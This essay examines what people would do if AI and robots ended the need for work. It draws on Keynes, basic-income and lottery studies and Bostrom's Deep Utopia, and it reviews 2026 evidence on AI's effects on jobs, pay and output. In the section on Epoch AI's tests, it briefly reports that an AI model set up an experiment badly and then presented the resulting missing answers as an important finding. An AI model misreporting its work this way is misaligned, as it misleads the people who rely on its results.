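Even if some people kept their jobs after full automation, many others would have no job, or none that paid enough to be worth doing. Calling them all idle would hide big differences. Suppose a truck mechanic loses her job to robots. If she has no other income, she is unemployed and poor. If she receives a share of the income the robots generate and spends most of the day resting, she has paid leisure. With the same income, she might instead coach a football team, look after her father and restore old engines. Nobody would pay her for any of this, but she would be busy, and other people would notice if she stopped.

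### Who receives the machines' income

The mechanic's income depends on who owns the machines and how the country shares the income from them. In the earlier example with 100 workers and 9,900 machines, the economy produces $20,000 an hour, and each worker earns $2 an hour. A 10% tax on the machines' income, divided equally, would give everyone another $19.80 an hour whether or not they worked. Without the tax, somebody who owned no machines would have to live on the $2. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes the general problem as wages no longer being a reliable way to distribute claims on what an economy produces.

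There are three main ways to share the income. With a basic income, the government pays everyone a regular sum out of taxes. Popular American proposals range from $500 to $1,000 a month (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023, *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*). A public fund can also own assets and pay a dividend, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does. Its dividend was $1,606 in 2019 (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Or people could own shares in the machines directly. Dividends and shares would pay more as the machines earned more, while a fixed basic income would rise only when legislators raised it. But people can sell shares, so ownership could become concentrated again. All the sums now under discussion are far below the "universal high income" that Musk has suggested.

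People with no work to withhold would find it hard to insist on any of these. Ruan lists bargaining power among the things that work provides besides pay. A strike would hardly reduce output, so most people's income would depend on voting and property law. That is a good reason to settle ownership while strikes can still reduce output.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

John Maynard Keynes assumed that people would somehow receive the income and worried about what they would do with their time. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within 100 years the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would be solved or nearly solved.

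Keynes's argument depends on distinguishing absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because they want to be above their neighbours, and these needs may have no limit. Keynes thought people would satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energy on other things.

Keynes suggested a 15-hour work week partly as a remedy for idleness. He thought that for a long time everybody would need some work to be contented, that three hours a day would be enough for most people, and that the remaining work should be shared as widely as possible. He looked forward to the age of leisure with "dread", because evolution and habit had trained people to strive rather than to enjoy. He saw the wealthy of his own day as an early example of people living without the need to work, and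 thought most of them had failed disastrously at filling their time.

The income forecast has held up well. Growth of 2% a year, the long-run American rate, makes people almost seven times as rich after 96 years. But people work much more than the forecast 15 hours a week, which comes to 780 hours a year with no holidays. Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half* gives recent averages of 1,300 to 1,800 hours a year per worker, down from between 2,700 and 3,500 in the late 19th century. The older and newer figures do not cover quite the same groups of workers, but the older ones are a good approximation, according to Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025).

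According to City AM's *Are we working more than ever?*, working hours fell fastest between 1913 and 1938, when Keynes was writing, and more slowly after the Second World War. German workers' annual hours fell from 3,284 in 1870 to 1,354 in 2017. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, put the long-run decline across countries at a little under 0.5% a year. At that rate, Germans would need at least another 110 years to reach 780 hours.

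The United States is an exception. Its working hours have shown no downward trend since the war, partly because women took on more paid work. AEI's *America Is Still Working* reports that women's paid hours rose by 30% over the 1980s and 1990s, while men's changed little. Some of the added hours probably replaced unpaid work at home, so paid hours alone don't show how much free time people had.

Working hours have fallen because people who become richer can afford more time off, not because jobs ran short. The World Economic Forum's *How much will you work in the future?* (2016) argues that hours will keep falling for the same reason if productivity keeps rising. But people have used most of the gain for other things. If income per person grows by 2% a year while hours fall by 0.5%, output per hour grows by about 2.5%, so people take only a fifth of the gain as free time.

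### Why people kept working

The simplest explanation is that people wanted more things. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, says in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024) that "greed has triumphed over sloth". He thinks a lot of the extra spending goes on competition for status, which corresponds to Keynes's relative needs. If two billionaires both want the world's longest yacht, economic growth can't satisfy them both.

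Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality. Most of the productivity gains since the 1980s went to people who were already well off, so typical workers had less extra income to exchange for free time. This must be part of the explanation, but many very highly paid people also work full time.

Some people also like their work or what comes with it. Ruan's list includes a structure for the day, an identity, company, status and the chance to learn skills.

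If human work added nothing to output, most of these reasons would lose their force. Bostrom notes that wanting more would no longer be a reason to work, because working would not get you more. The billionaires could still compete over yachts, but neither could win by working longer hours. Inequality would affect how people lived more than ever, but a poor person could not become richer by taking a second job. Of the four reasons, only enjoyment would be unaffected, and people can enjoy an activity without being employed to do it.

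The historical record probably understates how far working hours would fall if people did not need to work. Suppose a worker's productivity doubles and her wage doubles with it. She can afford more time off, but each hour off costs her twice as much in lost pay. The first effect encourages her to work less and the second to work more, which helps explain why hours have fallen so slowly. If she instead received a large share of the machines' income and could earn only $2 an hour herself, she would be richer and would lose only $2 for each hour off.

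### A thousand dollars a month

Researchers can observe part of this change by studying people who receive money without having to work. In the largest recent American experiment, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary. The payments went through the nonprofit OpenResearch, and research grants funded the experiment's design and analysis.

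Vivalt and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low household incomes, about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment raised household income by around 40%.

People who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, a drop of about 5%. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The share of participants with jobs fell by 3.9 percentage points. For each dollar they received, participants earned about 16 cents less, and their households as a whole earned about 29 cents less.

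Participants also recorded their activities in 15-minute blocks in a phone app. They used the extra time mainly for leisure, with small increases in travel and managing their finances. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small changes in the time people spent on childcare, exercise, job searching and self-improvement. Participants became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. They felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

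These results are mildly disappointing for anyone who expects people to use free time for study and care, but participants gained only an hour or two a week, too little to learn a demanding skill. They also had good reason to keep their jobs, because they knew the money would stop after three years and $12,000 a year could not replace most of their wages. The trial is good evidence about a modest basic income in an economy that still needs workers, but only weak evidence about life when work is no longer necessary.

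### Winning the lottery

Lottery prizes can be much larger, and winners keep them for good. Golosov and colleagues used US tax records to follow 90,731 people of working age who won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. They compared the change in winners' earnings after the win with the change over the same period for people who won later. Winners' earnings fell by about $3,800 a year, or 11%, and stayed lower.

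Most of the lottery winners saved much of the prize for later, so Golosov and colleagues treat it as income spread over the years. They estimate that households earn about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. For each $100 of extra wealth, annual earnings fell by $3.10 in the top quarter of households by income and by $1.30 in the bottom quarter. This is evidence against the idea that well-paid people love their jobs too much to leave them.

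Swedish lottery winners reacted less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared players who had the same chance of winning but received different amounts. A prize of about $140,000 reduced annual earnings by 5.5% of the average, mostly through shorter hours, and the effect lasted for more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, and their income from self-employment fell.

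*Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports a 2005 survey of Swedish lottery winners. Fewer than 12% had quit their jobs, about 24% had taken a period of unpaid full-time leave, 16% had shortened their hours, and 62% had done none of these things. Larger prizes made leave and shorter hours more likely.

Someone who earns $35,000 a year would stop working altogether with $70,000 a year in unearned income if each unearned dollar reduced earnings by 50 cents, the American lottery estimate. At the cash trial's estimate of 16 cents, it would take about $220,000. These figures are rough, since the two estimates differ threefold and nobody knows whether the effect stays proportional at such sums. But an economy with abundant machines could plausibly provide either amount, so the finding that most lottery winners keep their jobs is not good evidence that people would keep working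 after full automation.

Most of the prizes were also too small to live on. The median American winner gained about $44,000 after tax, or $1,900 a year over a lifetime. A winner's job still pays what it did before, and friends and neighbours still go to work. Golosov and colleagues chose lotteries because a prize changes one household and leaves the rest of the economy alone. After full automation, everyone's circumstances would change at once. The mechanic would have less reason to work if pay had collapsed and nobody expected her to have a job, but she would also have far more people to spend weekdays with.

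Tax records don't show how winners use their free time. Of the three large studies, only the cash trial measured that.

Retirement is the most common way to live without having to work, and it lasts much longer than a cash trial, but it is hard to learn from. Some people retire because they are ill, so a simple comparison with people who still work mixes up the effects of illness and free time. Retirees also have friends, skills and savings from decades of employment. If they fill their days well, that is encouraging for a 60-year-old whose job disappears, but it is much weaker evidence about a 20-year-old who will never have one.

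### When the hobbies become pointless too

People who had an income without working might take up gardening, languages and running. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made these pursuits unnecessary too. He calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose needs human effort.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes two levels of the problem (Hammerton, 2024). One is the loss of paid work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. His remedy is a culture of leisure that educates people for hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. Hammerton's review finds this part especially persuasive. According to The Independent, creating such a culture would involve uprooting the entire school curriculum.

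Deep redundancy would remove the need for effort outside work too. People now exercise to get fit and study to learn things. They would no longer need to if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept and an AI system could edit a language directly into their brains. Bostrom compares the things people must do to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together, and asks whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without these demands.

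He answers by adding one good thing at a time, starting with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly. He then adds experiences worth having, such as appreciating beauty or understanding a truth. Finally, he adds artificial purpose, which people already create when they play games. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole, but only by using a golf club. Because that rule is part of the goal, a machine that drops the ball in the hole doesn't help.

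Bostrom argues that needs can also come from other people, in reply to the objection that nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. If your friend wants you, and not your AI system, to write the speech for her wedding, only you can give her what she wants. Similarly, a family that sends robots to perform its rituals has not kept up its traditions. Bostrom also suspects that people hardly notice some subtler values now, such as honouring their ancestors, because urgent problems take up their attention.

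Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* accepts the point about games. Climbers still value reaching the top of Everest on foot, even though they could hire a helicopter. But the review finds some other answers gimmicky, such as having someone pledge to be sad unless a friend climbs the mountain. It also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. If people could redesign their bodies, nobody could agree on what counted as an unfair advantage.

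That is a real problem for elite sport, but a much smaller one for everybody else. Most people who enter a marathon know they won't win, and many could predict their time fairly closely. Similarly, people still take piano lessons even though recordings of Chopin's nocturnes are already better than almost any amateur's playing.

Hammerton's objection is about meaning. A prominent theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which people could not do if all their effort were redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that pleasure and beauty could make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle whether people would be idle, because they can be absorbed in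 activities that produce nothing of value in the world.

Deep redundancy also requires far more than the end of work. Robots that repair trucks would put the mechanic out of a job, but she would still have to practise to play the piano. Unless brain editing arrives at about the same time as the robots, people would face shallow redundancy first, perhaps for a long while.

### Whether anyone would be there to play with

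Bostrom expects most of the natural purposes that remain to come from other people and shared traditions. Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, thinks AI would weaken those ties. In *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* (2026), he argues that spending time together, a common answer to what people would do after superintelligence, requires other people whom you can meet, who want to see you, and whom you want to see. He argues that AI would undermine all three conditions.

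People meet at work, at university, and when they need one another's help. As a teenager, Borretti made friends in a chat room where he had asked strangers for help installing the Linux operating system. Today he would ask Claude. He still has the friends he made before AI, but he thinks young people will not get the same chance. The second condition fails because staying at home with AI-generated entertainment keeps getting better, cheaper and more convenient. The third fails because people who have never struggled for anything or learned a skill would be dull company.

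Borretti's first argument is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on jobs. He made many of his friends by writing open-source software, which he published for anyone to use. People took an interest in his programs because they were useful. If AI can write better ones, he can still program as a hobby, but people may no longer be interested in what he makes.

There is a little evidence for his second argument. In the cash trial, Vivalt and colleagues found no clear change in how much time people spent with friends, with children or alone, so more free time did not automatically mean more company. Bostrom also says in Clearer Thinking that some AI companions might become better friends than people are, and he can't tell whether our distaste for this is sound judgement or a prejudice the next generation won't share. If AI companions did replace human friends, his own answer would be weaker, because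 fewer people would have a friend who wanted them to write the wedding speech.

The claim that everyone would become dull is the weakest of the three, because it assumes that people learn things only when a job will reward them for it. Keynes thought poorly of how the rich of his day spent their time, but he blamed this on their lack of "associations or duties or ties", and he expected people to do better with more experience.

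Games and sport supply such ties without producing anything the economy needs. A football match takes 22 players, and replacing one with a robot would spoil it. Care is similar when the person wants a particular companion, as a child wants a parent. In art, performers may have ties to each other as much as to an audience. Even if a machine could sing a piece perfectly, the members of an amateur choir would still have a reason to meet each week, because they want to sing it themselves.

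Choirs and similar activities could replace much of the company that people now find at work, but they are voluntary. Someone who is shy, depressed or new in town now has to meet colleagues to pay the rent. With a guaranteed income and a good AI companion, that person could easily stay at home for years. Borretti's essay describes this group better than it describes the population as a whole.

The speed of the change would also matter. Keynes expected it to come gradually, as ever larger groups became free of economic need, and he recommended experimenting in "the arts of life" in the meantime. A town that loses its jobs over 50 years has time to start clubs and change what its schools teach. If robots took over most of the work in four or five years, a mechanic would lose her trade and her workmates at about the same time as everyone else in town, and the local clubs would not have room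 for everyone who wanted to join.

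## What AI has done to jobs, pay and output so far

AI has probably eliminated some call-centre jobs and some openings for beginners, but so far it has had little visible effect on total output, employment or pay. AI's abilities have changed much faster. In little more than a year, the best systems have gone from failing almost every freelance project they attempted to completing two in five as well as a professional.

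### Three paths to 2030

Whether an effect is small depends on what one expected. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what three rates of AI progress would do to the US economy by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September, and Korinek now heads the company's research on the economics of transformative AI. The scenarios are not predictions, and the economists attach no probabilities to them.

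The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ about 62% of American workers. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI does not directly affect in the model. A rough version of the central calculation is

productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can do × share of those done with AI × gain per task

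In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the economy's tasks, people use it for 60% of those, and it slightly more than doubles productivity on each one (0.8 as a logarithm). That gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, close to the full model's 13.4%. GDP rises by more than that because businesses also build a lot more equipment.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
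| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

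In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income is a quarter smaller but the economy is a third larger. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, and among workers, income shifts from office workers to people who work on building sites and in kitchens. Making up the cognitive workers' loss would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues note that people who lost work to Chinese imports mostly received no such compensation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that growth this fast would give governments the money to help.

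The 17.9% unemployment rate depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If employers could cut cognitive workers' pay at once, it would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of those workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly moved, 24% would be unemployed. So high unemployment in this model mainly means that wages have not yet fallen far enough. This fits Korinek's earlier point that weaker demand for labour eventually reduces pay more than the number of jobs.

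The average wage is even less certain, because it depends on how fast the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, it ranges from 9% lower than it would be without AI, if capital is slow to expand, to 30% higher, if capital can expand without limit at today's cost.

Even the extreme scenario is far from the end of work, with more than four in five cognitive workers still employed in 2030 and employers competing for people who can do physical work. But the scenarios don't represent the view that AI will create more work either. They assume that for every two tasks AI automates, people gain one new task (modest), half a task (substantial) or none (extreme). New tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and ran at about half that rate over the next 30 years. None of the scenarios considers a return to the earlier pace or a faster one.

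The model also omits advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It leaves out some of the feedback by which automated research leads to more automation, so it cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Korinek and colleagues describe its estimate of AI's effect on innovation as probably a lower bound. The scenarios are a good basis for judging the next three years of office work, but they cannot establish what happens after that.

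### How much paid work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that 358 freelancers supplied its 240 projects, which are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, graphic design, video, data analysis and web applications, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's version, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

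When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although The Decoder and Clark give 16.1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 41.3%, or about 99 projects (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

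A rising score can have no effect on employment for a while and then a large one. Suppose a client has 100 projects and would pay freelancers $600 for each, or $60,000 in all. The client lets an AI agent try every project first, at a cost of $20 for computing and $100 for somebody to check the result, and gives the failures to freelancers:

| Agent's success rate | AI attempts and checks | Freelancers | Total |
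|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $12,000 | $58,500 | $70,500 |
| 16% | $12,000 | $50,400 | $62,400 |
| 41% | $12,000 | $35,400 | $47,400 |

With these invented but reasonable costs, using the agent loses money unless it succeeds on at least one project in five. A client who tried it in July would have gone back to freelancers, but the same client would save 21% in November.

People would lose work in this example even though checking creates some. Freelancers and checkers together would earn $45,400 instead of $60,000. At the lower price per project, the client would have to commission 132 projects instead of 100 to bring their earnings back to $60,000.

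The remaining 59% of projects show that the agents are still far from replacing a freelancer outright. The index also leaves out much of what salaried employees do, such as noticing that a request makes no sense or remembering what a colleague wanted last time.

Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving AI its own staff's work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to automate his job in February, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI then built a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average.

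Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Some of the mistakes were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who did not already understand the experiment could easily have believed this finding.

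As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six newer models whose results Epoch AI published in November met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models still tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for firms that hope to use AI to check AI's work.

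Differences between the two tests help reconcile their results. A freelance project comes with a brief that says what the client wants, while Epoch AI's tasks require the worker to gather context and decide what matters. Epoch AI's staff are also specialists whose standards may be higher than an ordinary client's. Both results fit Narayanan's view that people will, at least for now, keep the work that nobody can specify precisely.

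At Epoch AI, Fable 5.1 did reach the required standard for basic charts. It usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Raising a model's success rate from 65% to 95% makes it a more useful assistant, but an employer needs the last few points to stop paying a person for the task.

### Output, productivity and the share paid to employees

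The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That looks closer to the substantial scenario than to the modest one, but one quarter's growth is a poor guide to a year's. Part of the growth came from investment in AI itself. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre later proves useful. The boom does create construction work, which is consistent with the more-work view, but it is weak evidence of how AI affects the businesses that use it.

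Productivity is a better measure of that, and its growth has not accelerated. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is respectable, since the model of Korinek and colleagues has output per worker growing by about 1.7% a year without AI. But it is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

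There was little reason to expect a big effect yet. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do about 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. With a gain per task of 0.30 to 0.45, the formula gives a total rise in productivity of between 0.25% and 0.4%. That is about a tenth of a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, which is far too little to detect in statistics that change by more than that when they are revised.

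Labour income looks more worrying at first sight. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 with a share below half.

This 49.6% and the 60% labour share in the scenarios measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that labour's share has already fallen by ten points. The 60% is a round, conventional value for everything people earn by working. The 49.6% leaves out what the self-employed earn, and it is a share of gross domestic income, which includes items that go to neither workers nor shareholders, such as sales taxes. The official series can serve as a test only if it is compared with its own earlier values.

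A fall in labour's share of American income would not show that machines had replaced anyone. The share had been declining for decades before language models existed. It also falls when profits grow faster than pay, and chipmakers have made extraordinary profits from the AI boom without automating their customers' jobs. The record low is consistent with the view that superintelligence would end human work, but it would have been quite likely without AI too.

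### Beginners and call centres

If AI is removing jobs, the losses should appear first among people whose whole job it can do. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI.

A relative fall in employment reflects job growth in other occupations as well as losses in exposed ones. If young people's jobs in exposed occupations fell by 6% while their jobs in other occupations grew by 12%, the relative fall would be 16%, and most of it would come from hiring elsewhere. The comparison still suggests that something went wrong for beginners in exposed work, but it doesn't mean that 16% of them lost their jobs.

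A fall of this kind would also hardly show in total employment, so one age group could have a real problem while the labour market overall was healthy. Suppose 22- to 25-year-olds hold one in 20 of the exposed jobs. If 16% of those disappeared and nothing else changed, exposed employment would fall by 0.8%. Cognitive employment falls by 0.5% by 2030 in the modest scenario and by 3.9% in the substantial one.

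However, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had no effect on earnings in Denmark, and Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting pay in occupations exposed to AI as mixed. Employment of software developers has reached a record high even as young programmers struggle. Companies have most likely become slower to hire beginners for work that AI does well, but AI is probably only part of the reason.

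Call centres offer a cleaner test because their staff answer routine questions, which chatbots can also do. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that the number of call-centre jobs worldwide grew for more than ten years, peaked in December 2023 and has since fallen by 5.3%. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

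The decline is slow, at about 2% a year. At that rate, the industry would take about 35 years to halve. AT&T's local telephone operators lost their jobs much faster. But the Philippine industry association says contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Some of those jobs may have moved from richer countries, so call-centre work could still be shrinking worldwide.

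In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who leave find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This doesn't fully support either forecast, because these workers have found new jobs, but usually worse ones. The scenarios also list these occupations among the most exposed to AI, so some of the workers may have to move again.

### Whether AI users work longer hours

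Huang predicts that AI will make people busier, which researchers could check by counting the hours people work. Humlum and Vestergaard did so in Denmark, and their results rule out AI having raised or lowered hours by more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a standard 37-hour week.

That is the best direct evidence, but it covers the period up to late 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot that answered one question at a time. Someone who now supervises several agents, each stopping every 20 minutes to ask for a decision, might have a quite different working day. Burleigh reports Huang's description of agents that harass their users, which fits that situation, but a chief executive's impression is weaker evidence than time records.

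Hours worked may also be a poor measure of how busy people are, because a person can do more in the same eight hours. The radiologists whose monthly number of clot scans nearly doubled may have worked their usual hours. If AI mainly raises the pace of work, Huang could be right about how work feels even if hours stay flat. But his forecast would then be hard to disprove, and a faster pace for the same number of people is a much smaller claim than more work for people overall.

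### Why quiet statistics fit both a slow and a fast future

Korinek and colleagues see two ways to explain the small effects so far. Either AI is a modest technology and its effects will stay small, or the economy is at the very beginning of a much more extreme path. Their own assumptions show how hard it is to tell the two apart. In every scenario, the share of tasks that AI can do and the share for which people use it both follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly, steepen and then level off. Multiplying the two shares at each date gives the proportion of all tasks done with AI:

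| | Modest path | Extreme path |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| End of 2026 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| End of 2027 | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| End of 2028 | 3% | 17% |
| End of 2029 | 4% | 30% |

The two paths differ by one percentage point at the end of 2026, and no existing survey is precise enough to tell them apart. The estimate that people use AI for a tenth of what it can do is an informed guess. It is based on a Census Bureau finding that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, lowered because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The estimate of what AI can do is based on records of how people use Claude. Either estimate could easily be wrong by half.

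Statistics that show little disruption so far should hardly change anyone's mind, and the absence of mass unemployment does not refute the extreme path. Suppose someone thinks the modest and extreme paths are equally likely, and that the chance of seeing little disruption in the 2026 statistics is 95% on the modest path and 85% on the extreme one. Seeing little disruption should then raise their probability for the modest path from 50% to only 53%.

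The calm doesn't show that a boom is starting either, since most technologies that have had small effects went on having small effects. The case for a fast path needs other evidence. Part of that evidence is the Remote Labor Index, where the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is much easier to explain if capability is growing quickly. But capability is only one of the numbers in the formula. Korinek told NPR that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact. Licensing rules, old computer systems and unreliable agents could keep use low for years after a model passes the test.

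Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which path the economy is on, although a recession or another shock could hide the early signs. By the end of 2027, AI use is more than three times as high on the extreme path as on the modest one, a gap that even crude surveys should detect. Surveys of how much work people do with AI would probably give an earlier warning than GDP or unemployment, which change only after firms have reorganised.

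### When forecasters expect AI to match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median answer is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

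If they are right, an accountant who is 40 now would be about 64 when AI overtook people in the last of the office professions. That would allow the decades that the more-work view depends on, even leaving robots aside. But the accountant's own job could go much earlier, because the question requires AI to overtake people in every such occupation, so the date depends on the one that takes longest. The date also refers to what AI can do, and firms would need more time to put it to use.

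The panel answered in April and May, before the best score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 16%. Many members would presumably give earlier dates today. It is hard to guess how much earlier, because freelance projects with clear briefs are among the easier parts of professional work, and progress on them may be weak evidence of progress on the hardest parts.

Ordinary Americans expect a lot to happen sooner. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August about eight tasks of increasing difficulty, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent thinks AI will be able to do six of the eight as well as a skilled professional by 2030, but people will use it for only 40% of what it can do. Under the model, these answers imply that GDP will be about 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

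Agreement between the public and the middle scenario is weak evidence for either. Views varied widely, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time on a task that suits it and 49% expecting it to at least halve the time. Most people have no way of knowing how fast a technology will improve, and the median of many guesses can look sensible without being very informative.

### Why today's systems say little about superintelligence

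People still have work alongside today's AI largely because it fails so often. A client needs a freelancer for the 59% of projects that the best agent gets wrong, and someone at Epoch AI had to notice that the missing answers were a mistake in the experiment. Superintelligence, by definition, would not make such mistakes, so evidence that people are useful alongside today's AI cannot show that they would be useful alongside superintelligence.

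Strong pay and employment now could even come just before a decline, as in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages rise and then collapse. Ten more years of rising pay and full employment would be as consistent with that pattern as with a lasting partnership between people and AI.

Bad news about today's jobs does not prove that superintelligence would end human work either. Call centres show that firms will replace people with software when customers mainly want the work done quickly. That is very little evidence of whether parents would accept a nursery run by robots, or whether voters would accept a court without human judges, and childcare and judging are the kinds of work most likely to survive a machine that can do everything.

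The most informative cases would be tasks that AI already does clearly better than any person, but ordinary jobs still include few of them. Even making basic charts at Epoch AI isn't one, because Fable 5.1 produces acceptable charts only most of the time. No employment survey taken in 2026 can settle whether people would still have work once AI was better at everything.
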